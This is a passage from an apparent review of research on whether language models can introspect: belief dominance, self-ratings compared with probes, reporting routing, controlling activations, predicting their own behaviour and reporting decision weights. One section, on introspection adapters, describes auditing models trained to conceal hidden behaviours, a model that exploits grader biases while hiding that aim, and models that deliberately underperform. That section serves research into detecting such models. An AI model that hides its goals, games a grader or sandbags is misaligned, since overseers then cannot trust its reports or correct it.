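A more specific quantity to report is how strongly a model leans towards one of two conflicting answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "According to the Encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York", followed by a question about the capital, and the models reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers call the internal representations of Paris and New York competing beliefs, and measure the strength of each with Patchscopes, the method described earlier for decoding a state into words.

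They take the state at every layer and every step of the reasoning, insert it in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They repeat this with several insertion layers. The score ψ is 1 if the answer's name appears in any of the continuations, and 0 otherwise. Belief dominance is the average score,

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_(ℓ,i), b)

where g is the reasoning, |g| its length in tokens, L the number of layers and b the belief. If the reasoning has 100 tokens and the model has 80 layers, there are 8,000 states. If "Paris" appears for 2,400 of them and "New York" for 800, their dominance is 0.3 and 0.1.

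The quantity seems to affect behaviour. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could steer the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases by amplifying one of the beliefs. They then sorted the dominance values into three clusters and asked the model to predict the cluster from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues compared the published accuracies with those of linear probes that received only the embeddings of two names, either the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome") or the true and the false answer ("Paris" and "Rome"). Nothing in this input indicated that the prompt contained a falsehood.

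| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer's dominance | Llama 3 70B, false answer's | Gemma 3 27B, true answer's | Gemma 3 27B, false answer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Probe on true and false answer | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Picking one of the three clusters at random would be right 33% of the time. The probes do as well as Llama and clearly better than Gemma. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names reveal simple facts, such as how often the named thing appears in training text, which affects how firmly a model retains what it learned about that thing.

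The comparison is not quite even because the probes trained on up to 450 examples and the models had 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to estimate dominance, but not that a model could extract it from 30 examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model then predicted higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the true one. Singh and colleagues reply that a model that estimates dominance from the two names would react the same way, since the injection changes its representation of one name.

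### Ratings from 0 to 9

A simpler approach is to ask a model to rate its own state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether such ratings match internal measurements. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and trained probes to measure wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At every turn they asked the model, for instance, how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9". The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They removed each question from the conversation so that it could not affect later turns.

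The probes passed two checks. Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its replies in a way that another model could usually recognise, and telling a model to sound, for example, happy or focused raised the corresponding probe score. The probes may still measure the feeling that a reply expresses more than any separate internal condition, but an accurate rating should at least match the tone of the reply the model has just written.

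The ratings mostly did not follow the probe scores. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus went up on average while the probe scores went down. Martorell and Bianchi also compared the rating with the probe at different points within each turn. The table shows the change in the rating, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation increase in the probe score. Each range covers the averages for the four concepts.

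| Where they read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Over the reply before the rating question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the next reply, when the user continued normally | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The rating therefore follows the state after the question much better than the state before it. The question also changes the state. It moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and so did a question about the length of the previous reply. Part of the stronger association after the question may be trivial, because the model produces the rating from the same activations that the probe reads, and these may already encode the number it is about to give. A model could in principle still use the earlier state through attention, but Martorell and Bianchi found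 no strong evidence that it did.

Martorell and Bianchi next steered the models along the probe directions while asking the question. The rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, and by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. In the two small Llama models also tested with 20 random vectors of the same length, only four of the eight effects exceeded those of every random vector. Still, the result suggests that the directions influence the rating. They link this influence to the causal connection that Comșa and Shanahan require for introspection, although that definition also requires the report to be accurate.

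The rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking among the four probes at random would give about 8. A test that shuffled the probes did find a slightly stronger association with the matching probe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing. Similarity between the probes explained little of this.

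A small calculation shows why influence is not enough for a measurement. Let w stand for wellbeing and i for interest, and suppose that the rating is

r = 5 + 0.5w + i.

Raising w by 2 always raises the rating by 1, so a steering experiment will find a real effect. But a rating of 6 could come from w = 2 and i = 0, w = 0 and i = 1, or w = −2 and i = 2, so someone who reads the 6 can't tell whether wellbeing is high or low. If interest varies more than wellbeing from one conversation to the next, most changes in the "wellbeing" rating will come from changes in interest.

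The ratings were not very specific to the model either. When Martorell and Bianchi asked the model how the *user* seemed, its answers correlated with its ratings of itself almost as strongly as its ratings of "the assistant" did. Neither the match with the earlier state nor the match with the right concept improved consistently with model size, though 27 billion parameters is small for a model in 2026. Martorell and Bianchi also used only one wording per concept and did not let the models reason before answering.

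### Training a model to report its own routing

Feelings are hard to measure, and a model's training data contains many descriptions of them. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) studies quantities with neither problem. In people, proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Geiping uses the word for a trained ability to report internal states that exist independently of the report and are not directly visible in the text. If the state changes naturally, the report must change too, even if the text stays the same. This requirement resembles Lindsey's grounding criterion.

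Most of the experiments use mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Other questions are about the model's probabilities for the next token, or what the logit lens would show at a given layer.

Training changes a model's weights, which can change the right answer. Geiping therefore took each answer from the same pass through the network that he used to train the report. An outdated answer would describe a state the model no longer has, and the model could only learn it from cues in the text. He also kept a running table of the most common answer for each token and question, and gave a tenth of the usual weight to examples where the table was correct.

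The models learned to report the top expert and their alternative predictions for the next token, among other things, but not the top expert's share of the routing weight. They could also do this in conversations longer than those in training, and could answer questions about their earlier answers to such questions. When the right answer had changed during training, the models mostly gave the current one. This would happen if they were reporting their current state, but also if they were using a rule based on the text, because training kept supplying current answers that would have updated the rule.

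Two tests check whether the model's reports depend on its internal state or only on the text. One test uses rounding differences, which sometimes cause a model to select one expert when it processes a text alone and another when it processes the same text in a batch. In these cases, the trained model usually named one of the two experts, but it did about as well as chance at identifying which one had been selected. The test is very demanding because the two experts' scores are almost identical.

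Geiping also changed the routing artificially. Models that had completed both stages of training stayed significantly above chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. If chance means picking at random from all the experts in the layer, a model could beat it by choosing from the few experts that usually handle a word, without detecting the change. The random replacement rules out this shortcut, and the models failed in that case. However, it also disrupts the processing a model would need to report correctly.

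Geiping's results therefore show that models can learn to give correct values for quantities that the text does not display. They are weaker evidence that the reports depend on the internal state. Training another model on the same questions and answers, and giving it only the text, would help to test whether they do.

### Controlling a state and knowing its value

Controlling an internal state is different from knowing its value. A person can raise her pulse by running upstairs without knowing the rate, and can read the rate from a monitor without being able to lower it. Similarly, a model might increase the activation of a bread concept when asked but be unable to report by how much, or it might report the activation correctly but be unable to change it.

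Lindsey tested control by asking models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while not thinking about it. Aoki and colleagues describe the result as evidence that models can adjust how closely their activations align with the word. According to *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found that almost every model made a concept easier to detect when asked to think about it, and that models asked *not* to think about it brought it back to the level it would have had without being mentioned. In both cases the instruction names the concept, so the model can follow it without any information about its current state.

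Ji-An and colleagues tested whether a model could control its activations when the target wasn't named. After the labelled examples, they asked the model to write a new sentence that fitted one of the labels, and its activations shifted in the direction that matched the label. Aoki and colleagues object that a model can shift its activations by writing an obviously kind sentence, because kind words produce the activations that the probe counts as moral. The effect was much smaller when Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's sentence with their own. Even then, Aoki and colleagues argue, the model may have been planning a kind sentence, and the plan could show up in its activations while it processed the inserted words.

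To exclude both explanations, Aoki and colleagues told each model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without saying what the score measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. Depending on the condition, it rewarded a high probe reading, rewarded a low one, or was random. Someone who sees only the conversation can't work out what the score rewards. The model has more information, because its cache holds its internal states for every repetition, each followed by a score.

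The researchers compared the two rewarding conditions at the last turn in 120 settings, one for each combination of four models, three datasets, five layers and two measures. The difference was significant in the right direction in 45 settings. This is many more than chance would produce, but 24 of the 45 were in the sentiment dataset, and every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. In the middle layer of the sentiment test, the probe reading rose over the turns whichever way they computed the score.

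Some of the sentiment effects might occur without the model having any access to its internal states. If the probe reading is already fairly positive, the model sees high scores in the condition that rewards positivity and low scores in the opposite condition. Because high scores are good news, a run of them could by itself make the model's activations more positive. This conjecture would fit the concentration of effects in that dataset.

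Baldelli and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the measure the same and instructing the model either to raise or to lower its score. They used 42 measures, most of them designed to have no obvious relation to the text, such as random directions among the minor principal components. In their first experiment, models wrote their own sentences. Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences.

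The researchers then had each model write sentences for the others to process, and scored each sentence from the activations of the model that processed it. Gemma and Qwen moved these scores by similar amounts, and no model was significantly better at moving scores from its own activations. Two weaker writers could not move Gemma's or Qwen's scores. If Gemma and Qwen were adjusting their states while processing any sentence, their scores should have moved with these writers too. So at least part of the effect comes from learning which sentences score well, and a model does not need access to its own activations to learn that.

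In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the sentence and tested ten models. They measured how far real scores moved the activations compared with random scores, and subtracted the result under the instruction to lower the score from the result under the instruction to raise it:

effect = (real − random) when raising − (real − random) when lowering

After 30 turns, the effect was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The effects are tiny, but in the two Qwen models they appeared within a few turns and lasted. Since the sentence never changed, these models must have processed the same words differently depending on the scores and the instruction. Baldelli and colleagues caution that random scores might affect a model differently under the two instructions, and the subtraction would not remove that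 difference. Telling the Qwen models how the researchers computed the score made no difference to the effect.

Baldelli and colleagues leave open whether this control is introspection, and their task never asks a model to state the value of the measure it is trying to change. Aoki and colleagues asked a question after each turn, but it was about the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative. A changed answer shows that the feedback affected how the model judged the sentence, but not that the model could report its own internal state.

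## Predicting one's own behaviour and describing one's own dispositions

A model's activations change with every token, but some facts about the model, such as whether it prefers risky bets, stay the same across conversations. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "state introspection" for a model's description of what is currently active inside it, and "trait introspection" for its description of behaviour it learned in training.

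A model's traits depend on its weights, which stay fixed after training. Training can also store a description of a trait in the weights, as in the earlier example of a model that calls itself fond of risk, so the model can report the trait without examining anything during the conversation. To detect whether a researcher has injected the concept of bread on a particular trial, the model can't rely on a stored description and needs a mechanism that responds to its current activations. Even a good mechanism of this kind may not help it answer a question about lotteries, because its current activations need not contain anything about how it would choose between two lotteries. A model can therefore succeed at either task without having what the other requires.

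Self-prediction is hard to classify because a model could forecast its answer to a question from stored knowledge about itself, or it could start working out the answer and report on that.

### Forecasting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues, who define introspection by comparing a model with a stronger outsider, asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked whether a model's answer would be even or odd if the prompt were to continue the sequence "1, 4, 6", and what the second character of its answer would be if the prompt were to complete a sentence from Wikipedia. They asked for a property rather than the answer itself because a model could give the answer by ignoring the hypothetical wording and responding to the prompt. The model could not write out its reasoning, and the researchers compared its prediction with its response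 to the same prompt in a separate conversation.

Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

An outsider could also learn patterns from such examples, so the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. For two of the models, the results were:

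| Predictor | Accuracy in predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Although GPT-4o was the more capable model, it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

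Two further tests suggest that the models used more than the patterns in their training examples. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated forecast of the second letter would be "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, not their probabilities. Even so, on this kind of task, self-prediction training reduced the average error in Llama's forecast probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training to predict another model reduced it only to 21.3. In the other test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

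Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" could compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and read off "u" in later ones. This would explain why forecasts follow a change in behaviour, since a model with altered weights computes a different continuation. It would also explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A long answer takes many forward passes to produce, and the models had to forecast without writing any of it.

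Self-simulation requires very little self-knowledge. The model works out its continuation and then reports a property of it, just as it would work out 36 and then give the second digit when asked for the second digit of 9 × 4. The difference is that anyone can work out 36, while the continuation depends on the model. Singh and colleagues therefore say that a model simulating its own forward pass would have privileged access but would not meet their requirement of second-order computation.

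The advantage was also narrow. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. Training in self-prediction improved performance on one closely related task in a benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves, but did not consistently improve performance on the other tasks.

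All the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the experimental design is still relevant. Later researchers have asked whether the advantage comes from being the same model, and whether models can report the reasons for their choices as well as the choices themselves.

### Being the same model or just a similar one

A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. GPT-4o and Llama have different training data and architectures, so GPT-4o might predict Llama badly just because the two models are dissimilar. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a test of introspection must separate the effect of being the same model from the effect of similarity.

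They used judgements about language because a model's preferences there are directly measurable. Take two sentences that differ in one respect, such as S₁ = "The cats sleep" and S₂ = "The cats sleeps". The model's direct preference is

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, and computed Δ_asked from the logarithms of the probabilities of the two possible answers. They did this for 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each pair of models A and B, they then measured how well A's answers matched B's direct preferences:

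r(A, B) = correlation of Δ_asked for A with Δ_direct for B

If A has special access to its own probabilities, r(A, A) should be higher than r(A, B) even when B is very similar to A. The most similar pairs were versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

The models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance by either method, so they understood the question. But their answers matched their own direct preferences only weakly, with no correlation above 0.25. More similar models matched one another better, although a model paired with itself had no further advantage once the researchers controlled for similarity. Pairs of unrelated models scored about 0.05 higher, relative to their similarity, than a model paired with itself. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result, even on nonsense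 sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer that could make all models agree.

This weakens Binder and colleagues' conclusion without refuting it. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also showed little ability to do so without such training. The comparison with near-twins also has limited power. Models that differed only in their starting numbers had almost the same direct preferences, which left little room for one to predict itself better than the other. Finally, a model could judge which sentence is better English from explicit knowledge of grammar, without trying to report its own probabilities.

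A closer test would be to fine-tune a model nearly identical to Llama to predict Llama's behaviour. If Llama makes its predictions by simulating itself, the other model should do almost as well, since it would compute nearly the same continuation. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would then be real, but it would come from features that Llama shares with closely related models.

### Decision weights instilled by training

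A forecast of an answer does not describe what led to that answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give to different considerations. The researchers invented the weights so that the right answers would be new to the model.

They wrote choices for 100 characters, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each one. The character chose the option with the higher score:

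score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here ω is the weight of an attribute and o is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −60, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 48 = 24. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 6 = 34, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

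The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights. They then gave each model new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained its choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers told each model to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. They averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the estimated weights.

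| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| After learning the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After training in self-report | .74 | .75 |

A correlation of .54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and .74 means about 55%. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite .80 as the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights.

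The researchers trained the models in self-report by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. They also tried 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not learned from examples, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these characters, the same kind of training raised the correlation from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond instilled preferences, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The models' existing ideas about Jean Valjean are not random, so training may only have made them better at putting a common-sense guess into numbers.

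For the instilled weights, the controls rule out such guesses. Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one, and before fine-tuning, when the models could rely only on common sense, they reported weights almost unrelated to the ones in use. The models couldn't have copied the weights from their training data, because the data didn't contain them. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own decisions, because they made those decisions in other conversations.

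Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be relying on a stored self-description. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to say that Macbeth prefers small condos, as in other cases of causal bypassing. Another model might describe its choices equally well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same 5,000 choices and ended up with similar preference weights, so GPT-4o's reports would probably describe GPT-4o-mini's decisions too. If so, the reports would not count as introspective under Binder and colleagues' definition.

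### Whether decision and report share a cause

If training stores the preference and its description separately, changing one doesn't necessarily change the other. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore looked for parts of a model that affect both. They taught open Qwen3 models the same kind of choices by training adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

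The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose accurately long before it could report accurately on its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83, although the training had included no self-reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never reported accurately. By the end, the reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain.

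The preferences also seemed to move to earlier layers during training. When the researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers, the model from the later training stage responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the model from the earlier stage. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available in an early enough layer. They tested this in the 14-billion-parameter model, which normally reported its preferences badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. This is better evidence than the comparison of two training stages, which may differ in many other ways.

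To look for a shared cause, they trained 32 pairs of small additional adapters, each for one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and gave inaccurate reports, while the other was added to the late version and gave accurate ones, though both chose well. The researchers estimated how much each component of an adapter contributed to decisions and to reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. For example, if three components contribute 4, 3 and 0 to decisions and 3, 4 and 0 to reports, the similarity is 0.96. If their contributions to decisions stay the same but they contribute 0, 3 and 4 to reports, it is 0.36.

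The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to decisions also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate group, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate group. The researchers then kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

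The method doesn't use the content of a report, so in principle it could apply to claims that nobody can check. But the two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that the method can distinguish groups but not individual models. An accurate adapter with a low score might be right for reasons unconnected with its decisions. Every accurate reporter used the late version of the model and every inaccurate one used the early version, so some of the difference between the groups may come from other changes between the versions.

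If a model uses the same components to make decisions and to describe its behaviour, it is less likely to be storing a separate description, but this does not show that it observes its own decisions. Suppose a woman consults the same shopping list when she buys food and when a friend asks what she wants. Her answer will be accurate and will depend on the true cause of her purchases, even if she pays no attention to how she shops.

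### Describing tendencies learned in training

Models' descriptions of their broad tendencies raise the same problem. Plunkett and colleagues took their method from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices and then asked them about themselves. According to Lindsey, a model trained on risky choices described its predisposition when choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking", although nothing in the conversation indicated this. Betley and colleagues also found that models that had learned to write insecure code said their code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that a model's pretraining text may already link unsafe code with descriptions of producing dangerous code, so that training the model on one makes it more likely to produce the other.

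Wang and colleagues later trained a model to be risk-seeking using only a steering vector, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey sees this as evidence of introspection. The trait is also a state here, because the vector is present whenever the model runs. But a vector that represents something like "risk" could push the model towards both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking", just as stimulating the right neurons could make a model say "love". The result shows that one cause can produce both the behaviour and the description, but not whether the model has registered anything about itself.

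Models often fail to describe what they have learned, or hide it because someone has trained them to. Shenoy and colleagues therefore trained an "introspection adapter" that makes a model describe its learned behaviour when asked. They started with one base model, mainly Llama-3.3-70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. Then they trained a single adapter A across these copies to minimise

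L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

where M is the base model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy i its behaviour, x a general question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y the correct description. Only A changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to work for every copy, it can't simply memorise one answer. A further stage of training on pairs of better and worse descriptions reduced invented ones.

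The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and training that discourages them from disclosing those behaviours. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the investigator could use the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examines a model's internals. The adapter also helped with a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader while concealing this aim. The model disclosed 16 of its 52 known behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the aim that connected them.

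False positives are a serious weakness. On models without the behaviours it had learned to report, the adapter often produced descriptions from its training set. In one test, 33.0% of answers from models that deliberately underperform described something of this kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that do not, which makes a single such answer weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

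Shenoy and colleagues believe the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single trained vector added at one layer raised the rate of correct descriptions to about 2.4 times its normal level. The information has to come from the rest of the network, here from each copy's own weights, as with the vector that Macar and colleagues trained to improve detection. The information was therefore accessible with little help, but the model might not have used it unprompted. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the reports are introspective in Binder and colleagues' sense, which would require a comparison with outsiders.

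### Introspection or self-modelling

Lindsey would prefer to call these abilities self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation, and to keep "introspection" for access to internal states. He accepts that a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models, and thinks this is because it has access to its own learned abstractions. In his view, that doesn't require the model to be aware of how it is processing information. His example is earlier work on how a Claude model judges whether it knows about a person or thing. The mechanism that makes this judgement appears to be separate from the ones that retrieve the facts, so the model can report whether it knows something without checking what it can retrieve.

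There is also a case for using "introspection" more broadly, to include knowledge of one's own dispositions, and Lindsey calls that usage "not unreasonable". People speak of introspection when someone works out what she wants or how she would react to an offer, and those are facts about dispositions. Binder and colleagues focus on privileged access, which a model could have to a disposition as well as to a passing state. Self-simulation also makes Lindsey's distinction between introspection and self-modelling less clear. If a model computes "Fuji" and then reports the second letter, "u", its answer is accurate, depends on an internal state and does not pass through anything it has written, which satisfies three of his four criteria. A stored description of a fondness for risk need not depend on the disposition at all, yet Lindsey's terms class both this and self-simulation as self-modelling.

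## Inferring one kind of introspection from another

If a model reports an injected thought about bread, this does not show that it could also report why it rejected a loan application, which is a different ability that the injection experiment did not test. A single model with the first ability but not the second would show that the first does not guarantee the second, although the two may still occur together in some models.

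### What each result leaves open

Each row of the table is an experimental finding, and each column is an ability that someone might infer from it. The cells contain counterexamples, and a dash marks an inference that people seldom make.

| Shown | Detection? | Identification? | Source attribution? | State report? | Self-prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shown | Qwen3-235B guesses "apple" | Gemma3-27B also reports injections after obsession prompts | Threshold alarm | Threshold alarm |
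| Identification | Qwen3.5-4B says the word but rarely reports an injection | Shown | Gemma3-27B "sees" the injected object | Push to say "love" | – |
| Source attribution | Model that re-reads the prompt | Tagging network | Shown | Tagging network | – |
| Decodability | Injected pain in Qwen2.5-32B | Injected pain in Qwen2.5-32B | Silent network | Wellbeing ratings that barely follow the probe | Silent network |
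| State report | Small model trained to report its token predictions | – | – | Shown | The same small model, whose forecasts did not improve |
| Self-prediction | Stored self-description | – | – | Stored self-description | Shown |

The threshold alarm is a hypothetical rule that prints a warning whenever a state vector is unusually long. It detects many injections, but it reports no measurements and makes no predictions.

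Decodability has no column because the other results imply it in a weak sense. If a model's answers reliably depend on whether there was an injection, its logits must differ too, and an outsider can read them. The reverse inference often fails. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, eight open models tested in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* did no better than chance at reporting interventions, even though a linear probe could decode the information.

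The silent network is an extreme case. Suppose one of its layers holds two numbers, h = (x, z). The first depends only on the text, and the second is 1 if a researcher has injected bread and −1 otherwise. The network computes its answer as

logit(yes) − logit(no) = 2x + 0z.

A probe that checks the sign of z is always right, but z has no effect on the answer, so the network gives the same reply with and without an injection. Real models are rarely this clear-cut. In the small model that answered YES to every logic problem, most of the information about validity did reach the output scores, so it was not a silent network.

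The tagging network has the opposite gap. It stores every item as a pair (c, o), where c is the content and o is the origin (prompt, injection or the network's own output). Only o can affect its answers. If "bread" came from the prompt and "granite" from an injection, the network correctly answers that the second item was injected. If asked what that item was, it can only guess, and with 50 equally common concepts it would be right 2% of the time. If only c could affect its answers, the network would name every item correctly but could only guess where each came from.

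A real model has no tag marking a vector as injected, so it has to infer the vector's origin from other evidence. A detector can therefore respond the same way to an injection and to a strange prompt.

### How the mix of trials changes the meaning of a report

How much that confusion matters depends on how common strange prompts are. Suppose a model claims an injection on half of injection trials, on no clean trials, and on half of trials with a strange prompt, such as one insisting that the model is obsessed with sushi.

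| Trials | Correct claims | False claims | Share of claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean, 100 injected | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, plus 100 odd prompts | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The same, plus 9,900 odd prompts | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |

On the first mix the model is also right about all 100 clean trials, so its accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Someone who saw only that test would trust every claim the model made. In the last row, where odd prompts are 99 times as common as injections, nearly every claim the same model makes is false.

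If the model never claims an injection on a clean trial, the share of its claims that are correct is

t / (t + f × r)

where t is the rate of claims on injection trials, f the rate on odd prompts, and r the number of odd prompts for each injection. The rates that Singh and colleagues measured for Gemma3-27B were 10.9% and 48.5%. With equal numbers of the two kinds of trial, only 18% of its claims would be correct. That figure is somewhat harsh, since the two-way test gave the model no good answer for the obsession prompt.

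For 90% of claims to be correct when r is 99 and t is 50%, f would have to be about 0.056%, or one false claim per 1,800 odd prompts. A small test can't establish a rate that low. A model that made no false claims on 100 odd prompts might still have a false-claim rate of 3%, and then only about 14% of its claims would be correct.

The model can still be useful. If its claim means only "something here is unusual", all the claims in the table are true, and an auditor might well want to know about odd prompts. Nobody injects bread vectors in ordinary use, so the value of the reports there depends on what else triggers them, which clean trials don't test.

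### Abilities that occur together

Counterexamples don't rule out a shared mechanism in some models, and Lindsey found some evidence of one. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best at reporting and naming injections and at keeping an injected word separate from a sentence. They also showed the largest effect in the experiment where an earlier injection made models accept a supplied word as their own.

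This is unlikely to be luck. If the nine models' rankings on different tasks were unrelated, the same two would rank highest on both of the other tasks about once in 1,300 times. But Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are closely related, so they would tend to rank together on almost anything. They were also the most capable models in the study, and general capability could help with each task through a different mechanism.

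Training also affects how readily a model takes part in introspective exercises. Lindsey notes that some older Claude models were reluctant to do so, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. A model's tendency to answer or refuse could therefore raise or lower several scores at once.

The pattern does not extend to the fourth task, which tested control. Every model represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but this difference was typically larger in the earlier and less capable models than in the models that did best on the other tasks.

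In Opus 4.1, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, both for detection and for separating thoughts from text. In the experiment on supplied words, it worked best slightly past halfway and was not effective at the two-thirds layer. Lindsey takes the shared layer to suggest that the first two tasks use common mechanisms, and the different layer to indicate that the third uses separate ones.

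The second inference is stronger. The test of thoughts and text and the test of supplied words inject the same kind of vector over the same kind of sentence. They differ mainly in what follows, so the difference in layers probably reflects how the model uses the injected state. The shared layer may simply be one that produces better concept vectors, since Lindsey computes each vector at the layer where he injects it. Detection, as he scores it, and the test of thoughts and text both require the model to name the concept, so a better vector would help with both. He acknowledges that the best layer depends partly on where the model represents concepts.

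He considers several narrow circuits the most mundane explanation of his results. He says his experiments provide no evidence for an alternative, that a model has one general representation of its "thoughts" that it can use to answer any question about them.

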